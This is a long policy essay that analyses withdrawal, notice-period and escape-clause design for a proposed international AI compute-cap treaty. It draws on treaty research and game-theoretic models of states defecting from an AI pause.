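Both proposals can be tested against one rule. Let N be the notice period, R the time the other parties need to prepare for a member's departure, and B the departing state's breakout time. The agreement is safest when

R < N < B

If the notice period is shorter than the time other states need to prepare, the departing state is free to build before they are ready. If the forbidden system can be built within the notice period, a state could announce its exit, start cheating the same day and finish the system while the others were still keeping to the cap. The others could suspend the cap sooner if they caught it, but a cheating state would try to hide the work.

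Finke arrives at four months by applying the upper limit to the outsider, since a member's notice must run out before the outsider is ready to train. This leaves almost no margin. If intelligence agencies took six weeks to notice the construction, the members would still be bound by the cap for six weeks after the data centre opened. Finke acknowledges that the figure assumes construction times stay the same and members have no reliable way to predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. Good chip tracking would give members more warning, so they could accept a longer notice period. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest competitor would need a couple of years to catch up.

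The lower limit is harder for Finke's proposal to meet. If the United States left and China had to build a new data centre to keep pace, construction would take between four and 12 months, based on the times Finke cites. Four months' notice is better for a member that is racing an outsider than for the remaining members.

Breakout time depends mostly on what happens to the chips. If the departing state has 100,000 H100s in monitored data centres and can run them at half their full speed, the rate Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, the chips together perform about 5 × 10^19 operations a second. In the invented case, training the feared system takes 10^27 FLOP before someone publishes the new method and 10^25 FLOP afterwards. A state without chips must first replace them and build a data centre, which adds at least four months.

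| | Breakout time with the old method | Breakout time with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stay in place | 7.6 months | 2.3 days |
| Chips removed | At least 11.6 months | At least 4.1 months |

If the chips stay, then under the old method Finke's notice period is shorter than the breakout time, as it should be, but MIRI's 12 months would be too long. A state that began cheating when it gave notice would finish more than four months before the 12 months ran out. Under the new method, no notice period works, because the state could train the system over a long weekend, which is too little time for its partners to prepare.

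If the chips have been removed, four months' notice is just short enough even after the surprise. If the state can replace its chips at once, twelve months' notice is about two weeks too long under the old method and eight months too long under the new one. But the state probably could not replace them that fast, because the MIRI draft would also restrict the sale of AI chips and of the equipment for making them. Finding another 100,000 chips could take years. The longer notice period therefore depends on removing the chips and on controls that stop the state from quickly replacing them.

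The deadline for removing the chips matters as much as the requirement to remove them. If the state can keep its chips until the last day of the notice period, its breakout time stays at 2.3 days for the whole year. A drafter should require the state to disable them within the first few weeks, under inspection. A state that planned to cheat might refuse, but the inspectors would notice at once, and the other parties would have most of the year to respond.

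### Making it harder to leave

The simplest way to make exit harder is to omit the right to withdraw. Finke would omit it if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington naval treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM and non-proliferation treaties. However, Japan ended the naval treaty at the first opportunity, which weakens that example.

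If a treaty had no exit clause and an outside competitor appeared, the members would also have to rely on the Vienna Convention. Finke thinks the competitor's appearance could count as a fundamental change of circumstances. This argument would be stronger than Hungary's in the Danube case. If the parties had left out the clause because no outsider could compete with them, the lack of a competitor was arguably an essential basis of their consent. But they would still have to meet the plea's other conditions, which Hungary could not.

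Scher and colleagues have doubts about their own withdrawal terms, and they name three further ways to make leaving harder.

**Mutual shut-off.** Each party holds a means of switching off the others' AI chips. Finke describes a version in which the parties hold keys to one another's infrastructure, and any party can halt AI development by withholding its key. A departing state would have to defeat the lock or replace the chips before it could train anything, so its breakout time could be long even if it kept its chips. But another party could also use the switch in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan, and a hacker who stole the keys could shut down every party's chips.

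**Licences that need renewal.** The chips work only with a valid licence, which expires unless the other parties renew it. A state that leaves therefore loses the use of its chips without anyone having to decide to switch them off. A 30-day licence would interrupt a 7.6-month training run very early, but with the new method a state could complete about a dozen runs before its licence expired. A licence for a set amount of computation would work better than one for a set number of days, as long as the parties reduced the amount when methods improved.

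**Hosting abroad.** A state's chips sit in another country, and its companies use them over the network. If the state leaves the agreement, it loses access and needs new chips and a new building. However, the host could seize the chips and use them itself. A small neutral host would be less tempted to do this, but it might not be able to stop a great power from taking them.

Shut-off and licensing both require chips that their owner can't tamper with. The parties to the MIRI agreement would still be developing such mechanisms when it took effect, so at first they would have to rely on inspectors with physical access to the chips. Hosting abroad needs no new type of hardware, but governments would have to move or build many data centres.

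### Would anyone join?

A government may refuse to sign an agreement that it can leave only by giving up its AI chips. The chips that could train a dangerous system also run the AI services that its companies, hospitals and armed forces use every day. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the 100,000 chips in the example would be worth about $3 billion, and losing the services that depend on them could do far more economic damage. A state that believed the agreement was failing, or that its partner was cheating, would have to weaken itself before it could act.

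Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most other subjects, and so to want a plausible way out. If the agreement leaves them too little freedom, they become more likely to break it, especially without shut-off mechanisms, because reputation would then be the main thing holding a great power to its word. Such a state could give notice, keep its chips and dare the others to act. The threat of protective action might be enough against a small country, but between the United States and China it would mean threatening a nuclear power over its data centres.

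Scher and colleagues think harsh exit terms are better than a cap that either power could abandon at will, which would offer too little protection when even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is, in their view, unacceptable. They expect most other countries to follow the two leaders, attracted by security and access to AI infrastructure or pressed by sanctions. These incentives give smaller states more reason to accept harsh exit terms than they give Washington or Beijing. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, and that advances in AI could make it less effective. Introducing the agreement in stages, as they propose, may help, because governments could begin with an ordinary right to withdraw and accept stricter terms once they had seen the inspections work.

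Negotiators could also combine the two proposals by setting different exit terms for each threat. If joint inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building a data centre large enough to reach the cap, members could leave on four months' notice and keep their chips. Members leaving for any other reason would have to give 12 months' notice and disable their chips at the start of that period. A member that wanted to race would then try to use the easier exit, so the agreement would need a rule against helping an outsider to build, and inspectors who could tell whether the outsider was a real competitor or a pretext for leaving.

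## Do agreements with these provisions attract more members and last longer?

Negotiators include these provisions in the hope that more states will join and that the agreement will survive when conditions change. Researchers have tested parts of this idea on large samples of agreements. For trade, there is fairly good evidence that flexibility helps states join and accept deeper commitments. There is much less evidence that it makes agreements last.

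### How common the provisions are

For *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos drew a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Huikuri and Shim put the sample at 234 agreements. The typical agreement has a fixed end date and a withdrawal clause but no escape clause. More than 80 percent of the economic agreements have a fixed end date, compared with just over half of the environmental agreements.

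Reservations vary even more by subject. When the agreements took effect, 32 percent of those on human rights had reservations attached, compared with 1 percent of those on economics. Negotiators therefore seem to choose different kinds of flexibility for different subjects, and the escape clauses that Rosendorff and Milner modelled for trade are not standard across agreements.

The number of clauses is a poor measure of how tightly they bind. Huikuri and Shim classified the exit terms of 2,519 investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors.

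| When a state may leave | Treaties | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 78 | 3% |
| At any time after an initial term | 1,235 | 49% |
| Only during set windows | 884 | 35% |

The other 13 percent fall into none of these groups. To measure how long a treaty commits a state, Huikuri and Shim added up the initial term, the notice period and the years the treaty keeps protecting existing investments after the state leaves. The total ranged from six months to 51 years. Under the treaty between Oman and the Belgium-Luxembourg Economic Union, a government that missed its 12-month window for leaving would be committed for another 20 years. A study that recorded only whether a treaty had a withdrawal clause would treat all these treaties as the same.

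### Joining and promising more

*Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (Kucik and Reinhardt, 2008) studies antidumping duties, the escape that WTO members use most. These are extra tariffs on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices, and let a government exceed its promised maximum tariff while staying in the WTO. Between 1995 and 2006, governments opened more than 2,900 antidumping investigations, about nine times as many as into subsidies and import surges.

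WTO rules allow every member to use antidumping duties, but a government first needs a domestic law that sets out how to impose them. Kucik and Reinhardt therefore compared states that had such a law with states that did not. Those with a law were significantly more likely to join the WTO, to accept tighter limits on their tariffs and to charge lower tariffs in practice.

Joining the WTO may also lead states to adopt antidumping laws. Kucik and Reinhardt found that states joining were more likely to adopt them, so a simple comparison would overstate how much the laws encourage membership. They modelled both decisions together to separate the two effects, and the three results held. Such corrections usually rely on a factor that leads a state to adopt the law but doesn't otherwise affect its trade policy, and it is hard to be sure that any factor meets that condition.

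Kucik and Reinhardt's results show that states with an escape option promise more and charge lower regular tariffs, but not how much more open to trade those states are overall. Ordinary tariff figures normally leave out antidumping duties, which a government can use to take back part of a tariff cut.

Two later studies suggest how the escape might have this effect. Ketterer, in *Antidumping Use and Its Effect on Trade Liberalization*, compared products imported by the European Union and found that the EU cut tariffs significantly more on those it had earlier investigated for dumping, perhaps because the investigations had reduced industry's resistance to the cuts. But these products may differ from others in other ways, such as having higher tariffs to begin with.

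*How WTO Commitments Tame Uncertainty* (Jakubik and Piermartini, 2019) examines how WTO members responded to import surges between 1996 and 2011. Governments with tighter tariff limits were less likely to raise their ordinary tariffs and more likely to use antidumping duties and similar measures. The study estimates that members would have been 4.5 times as likely to raise tariffs if they had been free to do so at will. This fits Rosendorff and Milner's model, but the 4.5 figure comes from a simulation, and the study doesn't show that the WTO would have broken down without the escape.

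### When states renegotiate

A scheduled end date is useful only if the parties use it to improve the terms. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, followed 2,043 investment treaties from 1962 to 2010. Most of these treaties let a foreign investor take the host government to international arbitration, and many governments did not understand what they had agreed to until an investor brought a claim. Haftel and Thompson expected governments to learn about their treaties from these claims and then ask for new terms.

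The data suggest that governments are more likely to renegotiate a treaty after facing claims. The model predicts that about 15 percent of treaties whose parties had faced no claims will be renegotiated within 30 years, compared with about 25 percent of those whose parties had faced at least three claims in the previous three years. A rise in claims against governments worldwide did not make renegotiation more likely, so governments appear to have learned from their own disputes but not from those of other governments.

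This fits Koremenos's idea that states renegotiate once they learn from experience who gains, but it doesn't test whether a fixed term helps. Almost all investment treaties have an initial term, usually ten years, which leaves few treaties for comparison. About a quarter of the renegotiations took place in the first nine years, before most parties could have left on their own, so states that both want to change a treaty evidently don't need to wait for a deadline.

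Treaties were also more likely to be renegotiated if one of the countries had recently joined the European Union, partly because some of the old terms conflicted with EU law. These treaties had a 28 percent chance of renegotiation within 30 years, compared with 16 percent for the rest. A change between left-wing and right-wing government in either country also made renegotiation more likely.

The evidence on bargaining power is mixed. Haftel and Thompson found that a change in the gap between the two countries' income per person had no effect on renegotiation. Huikuri (2022), in *Constraints and incentives in the investment regime*, found that a change in bargaining power was an important reason why weaker states managed to end or renegotiate their treaties. Income per person is a crude measure of bargaining power, which may explain the difference. If Huikuri is right, renegotiation results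 from changes in bargaining power as well as from learning.

### When members leave

In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 488 exits from international organisations since 1914. They describe these exits as typically strategic and costly, and often a way to press for change. Their 2019 study of the causes covered 493 organisations and about 200 withdrawals since 1945. They found that states were more likely to leave when their foreign-policy preferences had moved away from those of other members, or when other members had already left. More democratic countries were also more likely to leave. Nationalism was not the main cause.

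That study could not test whether flexible terms, such as escape clauses, prevent withdrawals, because nobody had recorded the flexibility provisions of enough organisations. Its results do suggest that political relations between members matter a great deal.

Organisations usually survive a member's withdrawal. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, are sceptical of any general link between withdrawal and an organisation's death. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, argues that the risk rises when a large share of the members leave at around the same time or a key member, such as the leading regional power, leaves. It adds that a single exit can strengthen an organisation by prompting reform.

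Huikuri and Shim count 176 investment treaties that states ended unilaterally between 1995 and 2021. India ended 75 of these, Ecuador 25 and Indonesia 21. These three governments account for more than two-thirds of the terminations, so it is hard to separate the effect of a treaty's exit terms from the effect of their policies. Huikuri and Shim argue that exit terms affect when a state can leave once it has decided to, but they do not claim that treaties with easier exits end more often.

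### Why flexible and rigid agreements are hard to compare

Comparing how long agreements last with and without an escape clause, even in a large sample, does not reliably show the clause's effect, because negotiators choose the clause to suit the problem. Koremenos found that states use fixed terms more when they are more uncertain about the future, so agreements with fixed terms face more shocks from the start.

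Simply comparing agreements that have an escape clause with those that don't can mislead. Suppose the clause helps agreements on both calm and volatile subjects, but states put it into 80 of 100 volatile agreements and only 20 of 100 calm ones.

| | With the clause | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Calm subjects that survive ten years | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Volatile subjects that survive ten years | 56 of 80 (70%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
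| All agreements | 75 of 100 (75%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

The escape clause raises the survival rate of agreements by 5 percentage points on calm subjects and by 20 on volatile ones. Yet agreements with the clause survive less often overall, because most of them cover volatile subjects, where cooperation is fragile. A researcher who could not measure volatility would wrongly conclude that escape clauses make agreements less likely to survive.

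The bias can also run in the opposite direction, if states offer easy exits to partners they already trust. Huikuri and Shim found some evidence of this in investment treaties. They assumed that the larger economy in each pair was the main source of investment and had more say over the terms. When that country was a democracy, it tended to accept shorter commitments from democratic partners and demand longer ones from autocracies. Their estimates, based on 1,287 treaties, imply that a fully democratic investor country would agree to a commitment about 1.6 years shorter if its partner scored 8 out of 10 for democracy instead of 2. The effect is modest, since commitments range from six months to 51 years. But if democratic partners are also easier to deal with, treaties with short commitments will have fewer serious disputes for reasons unrelated to their exit terms.

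The parties' history complicates matters further. *Design in Context* (Copelovitch and Putnam 2014) reanalyses Koremenos's data, accounting for earlier agreements between the same parties. It argues that if states design agreements deliberately, they should build on designs that have worked for them before. It finds that earlier agreements between the same states did matter to the design of later ones. For instance, the fourth food-aid agreement between the United States and Taiwan may have had a short term because the first three went well. Treating it as a separate response to uncertainty would exaggerate how much its term reveals about the problem and would count one long relationship as several independent cases.

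A sample of signed agreements also omits the cases in which states did not sign. If flexibility helps mainly by persuading reluctant states to join, its greatest successes are agreements that would not otherwise exist, and measuring that effect requires comparing them with the omitted cases. Huikuri and Shim tried to account for this by first estimating how likely each pair of countries was to sign a treaty in each year. Kucik and Reinhardt could study the question more directly because they could observe states that stayed out of the WTO.

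None of these studies compares how long similar agreements last with and without a given provision. Koremenos predicts that states will renege less on agreements designed for uncertainty, but does not measure whether they do.

### How far the evidence reaches

Most of these results come from trade and investment, where a single use of an escape clause does limited and mostly temporary damage. Escaping an AI cap could do lasting damage, so the finding that states accept deeper commitments when they have an escape clause may not apply. The option to suspend the cap might make a government more willing to sign, but that effect could be offset by the worry that a rival would suspend it too.

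Investment treaties, like an agreement between two AI powers, have only two parties, but states revise them slowly. In Haftel and Thompson's data, the parties renegotiated a treaty in only 0.6 percent of the years it was in force. Even treaties whose parties had faced several recent claims had only about a one-in-four chance of renegotiation over 30 years. An AI agreement might need new terms within months. The finding that governments learn mainly from their own disputes also suggests that a serious AI accident in one country might not lead others to reconsider their rules. A rival's sudden advance would be harder to ignore because it threatens the other party directly.

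Koremenos's sample includes security agreements, but the figures describe what states agreed to, not how well the agreements worked. Sixty-three percent of the disarmament agreements formally involve an international organisation in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. This fits the view that flexibility provisions can't resolve uncertainty about whether a rival is cheating.

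The research on withdrawals may apply better to AI agreements, because shifting political preferences and the loss of important members are not limited to trade. An AI agreement would depend heavily on the United States and China, and losing either would be the kind of exit that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in their draft, consider most dangerous to an organisation.

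## Would these provisions help an AI agreement survive a capability surprise, or invite defection?

Experience with trade agreements cannot settle this question, because a state that escapes an AI cap could do lasting damage. The arguments on both sides rest mostly on reasoning about incentives and on a few recent models of how states would behave during an AI pause.

### The case for flexibility

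States may never sign an AI agreement that they cannot leave. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* suggests that Washington might reject a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it, and that Beijing might refuse to pause while American firms were ahead. A right to withdraw partly addresses both concerns, because Washington could leave if its monitoring failed, and Beijing could leave if the pause seemed to be locking in an American lead.

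Rules written early are also likely to be wrong. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training compute makes a system dangerous, and they set their ban at 10^24 FLOP out of caution. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, both released before they wrote, had already used four or five times that much. If such a limit proves unnecessary or useless, a government that can neither change it nor leave the agreement may break it in secret, leaving its partner without warning, inspectors or compensation. With an escape clause, some of these violations would happen openly.

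Easy exit can even make cheating less attractive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two blocs that agree to stop racing and rely only on verification. Either side can abandon the agreement overnight, so if one cheats, the other can resume racing as soon as it detects the violation. The cheater gains only the head start it has built up by then.

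### The case against it

That head start may be enough to make defection worthwhile. Even if verification is almost instant, a state gains by cheating if it can do something decisive within hours. Slower inspections give it more time, and in the invented case a state with 100,000 H100s could train the feared system in 2.3 days. A state that lawfully uses an escape clause for a year has far longer, and its partner has agreed not to retaliate.

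A surprise can also tempt every party at once. The escape clause in the tariff example lost more than half its value when both governments faced political surges at the same time. If a laboratory publishes a method that lets anyone build the feared system, each state has reason to build it and to fear that its rival will build it first.

If the laboratory keeps the method secret, the provisions may never be used. An escape clause depends on a state declaring that circumstances have changed, and the state that made the discovery gains most by saying nothing. Its rival doesn't know about the discovery, so it has no reason to call a review.

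One country's withdrawal can also lead to others. Scher and colleagues want barriers to withdrawal partly because if one country left to race ahead on AI, others might follow. Research on international organisations in general offers some support for this concern, since von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states were more likely to leave after other members had left.

### Why a rising state's promises are hard to believe

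In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explained why a shift in power can ruin a bargain that both sides want. Robert Powell developed the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). The logic also applies to a state deciding whether to abandon an agreement and race.

Suppose State A has made a discovery that will leave it much stronger next year. A doesn't want State B to race in the meantime, so it promises B a generous share of the benefits later. But once A is strong, it can demand better terms by threatening to race, and nobody can hold it to its promise. B foresees this and may prefer to race now, while its chances are better. This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other and A makes its promise sincerely.

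To see how large the shift has to be, suppose the two states share benefits worth 1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the present value of all current and future benefits is 10. A race reduces each state's payoff by 1, and the winner gets all the benefits. If A's chance of winning is 0.5 today, B expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 from racing now.

The most that A can offer B this year is the whole 1. From next year A will accept nothing less than it could get from a race. If its chance of winning has by then risen to q, that is 10q − 1, which leaves B with 10(1 − q) + 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most

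1 + 0.9 × [10(1 − q) + 1]

If q is 0.7, waiting is worth up to 4.6 to B, and the states can make a deal. If q is 0.8, waiting is worth at most 3.7, so B races even if A offers everything it has this year. The bargain fails once q passes about 0.77. Powell argues more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts faster than the rising side can compensate the other for the shift.

An AI agreement could slow the shift, for instance by limiting how far a state may go while using an escape clause, or it could require compensation in advance. Unlike a state with a growing army, A could also give B the new method. That would remove most of A's advantage and B's reason to race, but two governments would then have a dangerous technique.

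### When would a partner tolerate an escape?

The tariff example can show how much a lasting lead matters. Each government gets 1 a round if they race, and the discount factor is 0.8. If a government that escapes must give up k, the agreement is worth 3.61 − 0.1k a round to each. When k is 5, that is 3.11 a round, or 3.11/(1 − 0.8) = 15.55 in total, compared with 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 for a permanent race.

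Now suppose that an escape by A brings it a permanent win with probability p and leaves B with nothing. B has to respond before it knows which way this has gone. If it stays in the agreement it expects (1 − p) × 15.55, and if it abandons the agreement and races it gets 5. It tolerates the escape only if

(1 − p) × 15.55 ≥ 5, or p ≤ 0.68

That is surprisingly patient, because in this example the agreement is worth three times as much as a race. The figure depends on two simplifying assumptions: later escapes are harmless, and racing always prevents the loss. The table shows the effect of relaxing them one at a time.

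| Assumption | B tolerates the escape if p is below |
|---|---|
| Later escapes are harmless, and racing always prevents the loss | 0.68 |
| Every later escape by A carries the same risk | 0.60 |
| Racing prevents the loss only half the time | 0.81 |

B is more patient in the last row only because it would gain less by leaving. The middle row leaves out any chance that B itself might win by escaping.

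The clause would fail sooner, because p also changes A's incentives. A permanent winner could behave as if its partner always complied, which is worth 4.9 a round on average, or 24.5 in total. In an ordinary round, with no political surge, escaping leaves A 4 worse off, since the fee is 5 and the gain is 1. But escaping also gives A a chance p of moving from 15.55 to 24.5 in the next round, which is worth 0.8 × 8.95 × p, or about 7.2p, today. Once p exceeds about 0.56, A gains by escaping in every round, and the fee no longer limits escapes to emergencies. A higher fee would raise that threshold, but it would also make the agreement worth less to both sides and make B less patient.

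Nobody can measure p for a real AI project, but the parties can influence it. A supervised training run of limited size, with the finished model in joint storage, gives the state invoking the escape clause much less chance of a permanent win than a year of unrestricted training would.

### Models of an AI pause

Game theorists have begun to model AI pauses, but they have said little about exit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, but its two states choose only once, so neither can leave later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, gives the most detailed treatment of an agreement over time.

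Gan's model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. During the pause, both stop improving their AI but go on adding chips. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would take 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. After two years of compliance, it would take only 5.7 months, although the visible gap would not have changed. The leader therefore has less time to notice a violation and restart its own programme as the pause goes on.

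Each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that nobody answers, 1 from a race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Monitoring that would uncover a violation at an average rate of m times a month costs each country 27m. If the leader has w months to respond, it catches a violation in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw), and cheating does not pay as long as

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)]/w = 0.383/w

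But neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from restraint, so the monitoring cost, 27m, can be at most 1.5. The two limits meet when w is 6.9 months, in month 18.9. After that, monitoring strict enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

| Version of the model | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
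| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Gan's test case is Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for the United States and China to pause for five years. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The more useful finding is that a pause becomes harder to sustain as chips accumulate, even if everyone complies.

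The countries in Gan's model have no withdrawal right or escape clause, but they can refuse to join, or restart after finding a violation. The model also has no capability surprise, since computing power grows at a known rate, but it can be used to estimate how large a surprise an agreement could survive. On the first day, a discovery would have to cut the follower's catch-up time by 43 percent to bring it below 6.9 months. By month 12, a 20 percent cut would be enough, and by month 18, a 3 percent cut.

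The partner's patience shrinks too. Suppose a country decides at a review date whether to forgive an escape that may leave it with nothing, and compares a race with what restraint is worth after paying for monitoring. On Gan's figures it would accept a risk of up to 39 percent at the start of the pause, but only about 4 percent in month 18. (Gan does not make this calculation.)

A state's right to leave also deters cheating only if the other side believes the state would use it. Gan reruns the model with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race. The leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation by racing, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after about six months. The agreement can then hold, but only until month 10.4.

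### One surprise under four agreements

Suppose the two states in the invented case have both capped computation and banned the feared system itself, so building it is a violation however little computation it takes. Each state has 100,000 H100s. In month 18, a laboratory in State A discovers how to train the system with a hundredth of the computation and tells only A's government.

| Design | What A does first | What B can do |
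|---|---|---|
| No exit | Reports the method, or trains the system in secret | Demand an explanation, and suspend its own obligations if it can prove a breach |
| Withdrawal on four months' notice | Gives notice, and is free in month 22 | Give notice the same day, offer concessions or prepare |
| Reviewed escape at a cost | Asks for permission and explains why | Inspect, object, or propose a tighter limit |
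| Expiry at month 24 | Says nothing and declines to renew | Offer better terms, without knowing why the talks are failing |

With no exit, A has no lawful way to use its discovery. That may be enough to stop a cautious government, but a government that expects B to find the same method soon has a strong reason to train the system secretly. B's remedies are slow. Even under the fast procedure in the MIRI draft, A would have 36 hours to acknowledge B's concern and five days to answer it, by which time a training run of 2.3 days would be over. Inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours of an order from the Executive Council, but such an order requires consensus, so as the draft stands A could block an inspection on its own territory.

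Free withdrawal gives B a warning. If B gives notice on the same day, both states are released together in month 22, and A's only advantage is what it already knew. But the notice period also creates a danger, because B now knows roughly when A will become stronger. By Fearon's reasoning, B's best chance to race, or to attack A's data centres, is before month 22. A could also train the system during the notice period.

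A reviewed escape clause works best for a government that wants protection more than a lead. If A fears that others will soon discover the method, it can ask to build a larger defensive model, accept B's inspectors and pay the agreed price. B learns from the request that the feared system has become cheap to build, and both can tighten their limits during the review. A government that mainly wants a lead will not apply, because applying would reveal its secret. The clause does little to stop that government, which would have to cheat, as it would under an agreement with no exit.

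With a fixed expiry date, A can free itself without breaking any promises. It prepares for six months, lets the agreement lapse and trains the system in the first week of month 25. B sees only that A has become difficult to negotiate with. A nearby end date has one advantage in Gan's model. At month 18, a secret programme would need about seven months to catch up, so the scheduled restart would come first, but a hundredfold saving removes that protection.

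The designs work better if the laboratory publishes its method, because both governments then learn of it on the same day. If neither expects to win a race, they can use the six months before expiry to negotiate a lower cap, and even the agreement with no exit can survive if they amend it. Under free withdrawal, each may give notice for fear that the other will, but neither gets out earlier by doing so. The reviewed escape is harder to apply here, because both states can make an equally good case for relief, and granting both requests would allow a supervised race.

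None of the four would reliably stop a secret run that takes 2.3 days. The MIRI draft's list of approved training techniques would do more, because it covers discoveries nobody foresaw, as long as inspectors can see what the chips are doing.

### How binding should the agreement be?

Some experts doubt that states or companies will slow down, whatever the exit terms. In the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), experts were sceptical before the September summit that the two presidents would act, but did not rule it out. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes the leading laboratories as being in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage, and investors reward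 speed. Martin also thinks an indefinite pause is impractical if people in the industry believe that somebody will eventually build the technology.

Dario Amodei would rather limit the speed of AI development than halt it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordinating among democracies on safety standards and the rate of progress, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

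In early December Amodei qualified this, saying he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China, as Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reports that he put the chances of such a freeze at "very low" but said "we should try". EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he also doubted such a deal would last, and hoped broader measures such as regulation and chip controls might gain a year or two for safety work.

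Pacing fits the theory of commitment problems quite well, because a slower shift in power leaves more room for a bargain. Pacing is riskier if only one side does it. In Gan's simulations, requiring the leader to do its research with a model some months old raised the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 87 percent when the follower kept racing. The follower could then catch up late, when the systems were most dangerous. Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the delay Gan simulated, so its effect should be smaller.

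Finke accepts a binding cap but wants each government to remain free to change its mind, so that none is driven to break the agreement. Finke also raises the possibility of limiting what AI systems can do, such as copying themselves without human help, instead of limiting the computation used to train them. A training method that needs less computation would not make such a limit obsolete. But nobody has yet defined levels of capability in a way that developers could not game.

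Scher and colleagues want the highest barriers to exit, and not only because they fear a rival's lead. They think a race to superintelligence would destroy the winner along with everyone else, so the gain from defecting is an illusion. If every government believed that, none would be tempted to defect and easy exit would do little harm. The barriers are for governments that don't believe it, or that stop believing it when a discovery makes winning seem possible.

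The paper could have gone further and proposed scrapping the existing chips and the industry that makes them. It says a defector might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would also lose the AI services they use now. It also concedes that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that had already given up its chips could hardly choose to build it.
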